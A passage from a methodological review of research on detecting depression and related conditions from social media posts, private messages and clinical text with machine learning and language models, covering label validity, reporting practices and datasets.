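Ernala and colleagues, Harrigian and Dredze, and Kelley and colleagues all tested models that depend on counting words, which were ordinary tools for their time. We can't tell from those models' failures what a large language model could infer from the same posts.

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a preprint meta-analysis, reports an average accuracy of 0.80 across 43 studies and an average AUC of 0.79 across the 14 that reported one. Balanced accuracy, which gives the depressed and non-depressed groups equal weight, averaged 0.71 in 16 studies. Accuracy was highest when the text came from structured clinical interviews, where people have usually been asked about their symptoms, so the averages are a weaker guide to performance on ordinary social media posts. The averages also measure agreement with whatever labels each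 team used, and *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) still gives forum membership and statements such as "I have depression" as examples of how researchers often identify cases.

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, including De Choudhury, avoided proxy labels and gave language models private Instagram messages, which are far richer material than public tweets. Eighty adolescents had donated the messages, about 2.4 million in all. These participants came from a larger study of depression and suicide risk that deliberately included many young people at high risk.

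The team used ten language models to predict each participant's answers to eight sets of questions about the past month. They gave the models messages from the same 30 days, which avoids the mismatch of dates in De Choudhury's 2013 study. In the most successful version, a search system first searched for relevant messages using phrases that resembled real conversation, such as someone saying they can't sleep because they keep doing something. The models then estimated a score for each set of questions.

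| What the questions measured | Correlation between predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health, suicide or self-harm | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 0.31 |
| Negative experiences with peers | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbance linked to social media | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
| Social support | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

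With about 80 people, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the negative ones may be close to zero. The models did best on things that happen in messages, such as insults or conversations about self-harm, and had little or no success predicting how participants felt about their lives. The highest correlation was for how often people talked about mental health, which a keyword or a forum membership also picks up.

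Ding and colleagues also found that predictions could be close to the true scores and still be uninformative. When models predicted how much participants compared themselves with others, the predictions scored 83% on a measure of closeness where 100% is a perfect match. But the models gave most participants similar scores, with less than half the real variation, and the predictions could not be used to identify who compared themselves more.

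The researchers then examined 204 of the explanations the models wrote before answering, half from the more accurate predictions and half from the less accurate. One model found friends offering a participant comfort and practical help and predicted a social support score of 3.8, but the participant's actual score was 0. Another found no messages linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal and predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but the participant had scored 3.33. Ding and colleagues argue that a better model would not fully prevent such errors, because a message can show that a friend offered support without showing whether it helped.

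That argument is plausible, but the study can't show how much better a stronger model would do. To protect the messages, the team ran everything on secure local computers, so they could use only open-weight models and not the strongest commercial ones. No person read the messages, so the models can't be compared with human readers. The models received only text and basic details such as the time of each message, not the content of photos or videos. None of the eight measures was a depression score, so the study didn't test how well a current language model could predict one from the same conversations.

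## How later research responded

If Chancellor and De Choudhury's criticism changed the field, more researchers should be taking their labels from questionnaires or clinical assessments, and more should be reporting how they built their models. Two later literature surveys allow a partial check, but neither repeats the 2020 counts exactly, so only some of the figures are comparable.

### Twitter studies up to 2021

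Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 164 papers published from 2013 to 2021. They discuss the 2020 review at length and build on its reporting standards. They counted labels by dataset because teams often reuse one another's data, and found 119 datasets with a usable description.

Only 16 of these datasets (13%) had labels from outside the collected tweets. Twelve relied on questionnaires or on what users told the researchers about their periods of illness, and four on news reports of suicides or data donated by bereaved families. The researchers found their cases by searching for keywords in 51 datasets and for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with depression" in 29. Someone read the matches in 54 of those 80 datasets, but only 22 had readers with a background in mental health. For another 14 datasets, the papers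 don't explain where the labels came from.

Di Cara and colleagues counted 17 of the 75 papers in the 2020 review (23%) as having labels from an outside source. The lower figure of 13% doesn't show that practice got worse, because it is a share of datasets rather than papers, it covers only Twitter, and the periods behind the two figures overlap by six years.

Even the questionnaire labels were inconsistent. Some teams counted a CES-D score above 22 as depression, while others required more than 30. Weak labels also spread because papers reused datasets. Ten papers used the 2015 CLPsych data that Harrigian and Dredze later re-examined, and four used a set of tweets labelled for positive or negative tone rather than mental health.

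Di Cara's team looked for changes in reporting by comparing papers published before 2020 with those from 2020 and 2021. They checked whether each paper described its data preparation, features, algorithm and validation, and found little change. The later papers described their features and algorithms less often. But this was an early test, because 36 of the 75 later papers came out in 2020, and researchers must have written many of them before the review appeared in March.

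Di Cara and colleagues judged that only 44 of the 164 papers (27%) gave enough detail for another team to replicate the study, and only six shared their code or offered to. This test is stricter than the review's five facts because it includes how researchers labelled and prepared their text, which can determine what a model learns. For example, many text-cleaning programs delete pronouns as filler, although first-person pronouns are a known sign of depression. Researchers who found their cases by searching for certain words also rarely made clear whether they had removed those words before training. If they left them in, a model could score well just by detecting the search terms.

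Di Cara and colleagues usefully extend the 2020 list by asking researchers to state how they defined the condition when labelling the data, and whether they are predicting something about a person or a single tweet. They had hoped to count how many studies did each, but too few papers included this information.

### Language-model studies up to 2024

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey of the years when researchers moved to language models. It covers 201 papers from 2019 to 2024, three quarters of them published in the last two years of that period. It defines large language models broadly, and 124 of the papers used BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers mostly use to turn text into numbers for a classifier. Only 10 used GPT-4. The survey is therefore mainly about a newer kind of classifier and contains little about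 chatbots.

Of the papers, 133 used social media data. Reddit has replaced Twitter as the main source, with 72 papers using Reddit and 44 using Twitter. Another 62 papers used interviews, therapy transcripts and similar material, and 10 used health records.

A few counts from the three surveys have definitions close enough to set side by side:

| | 75 studies, 2013–2018 | 164 Twitter studies, 2013–2021 | 201 language-model studies, 2019–2024 |
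|---|---|---|---|
| Studied depression | 49% | 57% | 74% |
| Studied suicidality | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| Studied anxiety | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Reported the number of samples | 95% | – | 86% |
| Named the algorithm | 97% | 97% | – |
| Described the validation | 96% | 82% | – |
| Reported performance | 93% | – | at least 93% |

The field has focused further on depression, and there is no sign of better reporting. The share of papers reporting the size of their data fell from 95% to 86%, but this may be partly due to a difference in counting. Bleuze and colleagues counted only papers that gave the number of documents, such as posts or clinical notes, whereas Chancellor and De Choudhury would probably have counted a paper that gave only the number of people. Still, 122 of the 201 papers (61%) didn't report how many people were in their data, which matters because a dataset of 10,000 posts might come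 from 10,000 people or from 50.

The figures on labels are harder to compare, and we can't tell from them whether questionnaires have become more common in research on social media. Bleuze and colleagues found that 64 papers (32%) named a standard psychiatric tool or classification, most often the PHQ questionnaire for depression. In the 2020 review, 14 of 75 papers (19%) used a screening questionnaire. But 68 of the newer papers used no social media data, and all 64 could be among them. Some of the 64 used the questionnaire only to structure an interview, then fed the transcript to the model.

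In 137 of the 201 papers that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, researchers used a labeling method of their own, such as keywords or forum membership, or didn't explain how they got their labels. Trained clinicians provided labels in only 17. Bleuze and colleagues also found papers that treated depression as the same thing as negative mood, and one whose guidelines for grading depression were criteria for grading suicidal thoughts and plans. Chancellor and De Choudhury had described the same problems of definition, but Bleuze's team identified them independently and didn't cite the 2020 review.

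A widely used dataset from eRisk, a series of competitions in detecting illness early, shows how hard it is to improve proxy labels without replacing them. The organizers collected posts from 892 Reddit users and labelled 137 of them as depressed because those users had clearly stated a diagnosis. The controls were mostly random users, but the organizers added some who posted in the depression forum without stating a diagnosis. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the topic, as Shen and Rudzicz's anxiety models did. But the "healthy" controls from the depression forum are probably depressed more often than random users.

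Researchers now discuss such limits, but often in little depth. Bleuze and colleagues divided a study into five steps (choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the model and planning for its use) and looked for any mention of bias or clinical usefulness at each. Of the papers they reviewed, 164 (82%) mentioned either at one or more steps, but only 41 (20%) did so at three or more. A paper could qualify just by noting that it had far fewer depressed than healthy examples, which is a routine technical problem.

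Only 38 papers questioned whether their label was a valid marker of the condition, so at least 99 of the 137 papers with custom or unexplained labels did not.

Bleuze and colleagues think closer work with clinicians would help. Of the 201 papers they reviewed, 76 had at least one author with a medical affiliation, and these teams relied less on social media and studied a wider range of conditions. Hospital researchers can also get patient data more easily, so the pattern doesn't show that having a clinician on the team improves a study. None of the 201 papers described a rigorous test in realistic clinical conditions, and Bleuze's team knew of none whose system was in routine care.

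The survey shares a weakness with the 2020 review, because one person extracted the data from all the papers. However, three of the researchers independently screened a sample of 100 search results, and their agreement was good.

### Cleaner data with the same labels

Researchers who cite the 2020 review may follow only part of its advice. In *MindSET*, Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) cite it when they warn that models trained on messy data may learn accidental patterns. They did the cleaning that Chancellor and De Choudhury had found to be rare, removing duplicates, sexually explicit material and non-English posts from a large collection of Reddit posts. The resulting dataset covers about 50,000 people with one of seven conditions, including depression, PTSD and autism, and 170,000 controls.

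The labels still come from self-reported diagnoses. The team searched mental health forums for statements such as "I was officially diagnosed with depression by my doctor". Because they had no clinical assessments, they treated the matches as "gold labels". They cite an accuracy of 96.4% for the search pattern in identifying people who report a diagnosis, but nobody checked whether the diagnoses were real or current.

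Mankarious and colleagues took care to keep the task from being trivial by removing posts about mental health from the diagnosed users' histories and excluding anyone who had posted about it from the controls. But this exclusion creates a new difference between the groups, because only the diagnosed users have discussed their mental health in public. A model could learn to recognize people who are open about their lives, as Harrigian and Dredze suspected of theirs. The analysis by Mankarious and colleagues is consistent with this concern, since all seven diagnosed groups scored higher than the controls on a measure of personal, self-disclosing language. The diagnosed users' posts were also about 50% longer.

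Mankarious and colleagues' best depression model had an F1 score of 86, compared with 70 for a model trained on an older Reddit dataset. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found; 100 is perfect.) Most of that gain comes from classifying all of a person's posts together, whereas the older model classified each post separately. When the team used the older method on their own data, the F1 score was 76.

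They take such gains as evidence of cleaner data, but each model was tested on cases from its own dataset. A higher score could equally mean that the new groups are easier to tell apart. Finding out which is true would require testing both models on the same people, preferably people with a clinical assessment.

### Labelling symptoms

Another response is to tie labels more closely to a clinical definition. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, cite the 2020 review for the point that weak or yes-or-no labels limit a model's clinical use. They had psychologists and other licensed professionals read 1,017 social media posts, highlight the phrases that expressed depression, and mark which of 12 symptoms each post showed, such as loss of pleasure, disturbed sleep or hopelessness.

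This supplies the missing link between definition and label by showing readers which symptom a label refers to and which words support it. Readers can also check whether a model relied on the same words.

The labels still describe posts, not the people who wrote them. The professionals read about 90 words at a time and did not assess the writers, so they could not know how long a symptom had lasted or whether it interfered with someone's life, both of which matter for a diagnosis. They were also limited to symptoms that people write about. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm appeared in 57% of the posts, while changes in appetite, a standard symptom of depression, appeared in 3%, so a model that depends on posts will seldom detect them.

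Bolegave and Bhattacharya used the posts to test three commercial language models from early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. They asked each model to explain the signs of depression in a post, then compared the explanation with the professionals' labels. The F1 scores for naming the right symptoms were between 0.55 and 0.63 out of 1. Yet GPT-4.1, which was also one of the models tested, gave the explanations average coherence ratings of at least 4.9 out of 5. The keyword matching used for scoring may have missed some correctly named symptoms, but the gap is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it reads well.

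### Whether to predict a diagnosis at all

Chancellor and De Choudhury wanted researchers to define a disorder clinically and then show that their labels measure it. In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, Shani and Stade agree that labels need validation but doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis is usually the right thing to predict. They want measures that are *dimensional*, recording how severe a problem is, and often *transdiagnostic*, capturing something several disorders share, such as avoidance or fear.

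They argue for severity scores because people whose symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis can still be impaired, and many people cross back and forth over the diagnostic threshold from week to week. A yes-or-no label therefore depends partly on the day of the assessment. Researchers can always apply a cut-off to severity scores later, but they can't tell from yes-or-no labels who was close to the threshold.

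The argument against predicting single disorders is that they overlap and vary widely. Someone with one anxiety disorder is six times more likely than other people to have another, and two people with major depression may have no symptoms in common. Kelley and colleagues' model did not separate depression from anxiety, which may be roughly what one should expect given this overlap. The failure matters less if the aim is to measure general distress.

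Shani and Stade accept that clinicians need categories for some treatment decisions. They also warn that a validated questionnaire can mislead outside its intended setting. The PHQ-9, for example, was designed for general practice and wrongly flags many patients in psychiatric clinics.

Most studies still predict categories rather than continuous scores. In Di Cara and colleagues' survey, 147 of 164 studies predicted a category and nine a continuous score. Among the 201 language-model studies, 146 used yes-or-no labels and 19 used continuous questionnaire scores. The choice depends largely on the source of the labels, since researchers cannot tell from a tweet announcing a diagnosis how ill the person is.

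No team could afford to interview the 50,000 people in MindSET, and many researchers who work with public posts never contact the people who wrote them. Shani and Stade suggest that researchers try to improve their measures one step at a time. For example, a team could keep its proxy labels but compare them with clinical assessments in a subsample. With 200 randomly chosen people, it could estimate the share who had the condition to within about seven percentage points. It would be hard to get all 200 to take part, though, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

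### Data that others can use

Proxy labels have also seemed attractive because public posts are easier to share than patient records. Chancellor later co-authored a review of alternatives to social media data, *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026). In it, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues looked for collections of text from sources such as interviews, health records and essays. They give the total as 45, though their table lists 48.

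Nine of those 48 datasets are public, eight are available under a data use agreement, and seven are restricted. Puspo and colleagues could not establish whether anyone else can get the other 24. Only three of the public datasets come from clinics. All three are in Chinese, and the largest has 1,160 records. A team that wants tens of thousands of clinical records in English will probably need to partner with a hospital.

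Using data from outside social media doesn't guarantee better labels either. Puspo and colleagues include song lyrics, poems, Babylonian tablets and several online forums, where researchers again relied on self-disclosure or keywords. They cite the 2020 review when they complain that most papers don't explain the choice of diagnostic tool.

Proxy-labelled data can also be hard to share. Mankarious and colleagues built MindSET, a proxy-labelled dataset, partly because Reddit had restricted Pushshift, the service behind several older datasets, which meant researchers could no longer pass those datasets on. They offer their own data on request, under a data use agreement. MindSET covers far more people than the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a collection of 621 interviews designed to support the diagnosis of depression, anxiety and PTSD, but the two are available on similar terms.

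Puspo and colleagues suggest that language models could label text according to formal diagnostic criteria, even where few clinicians are involved. This would make labels more consistent, but they could still be wrong, as Ding and colleagues' tests on private messages showed. Labels from a language model would need to be checked against clinical assessments or questionnaires, just as labels based on hashtags do.
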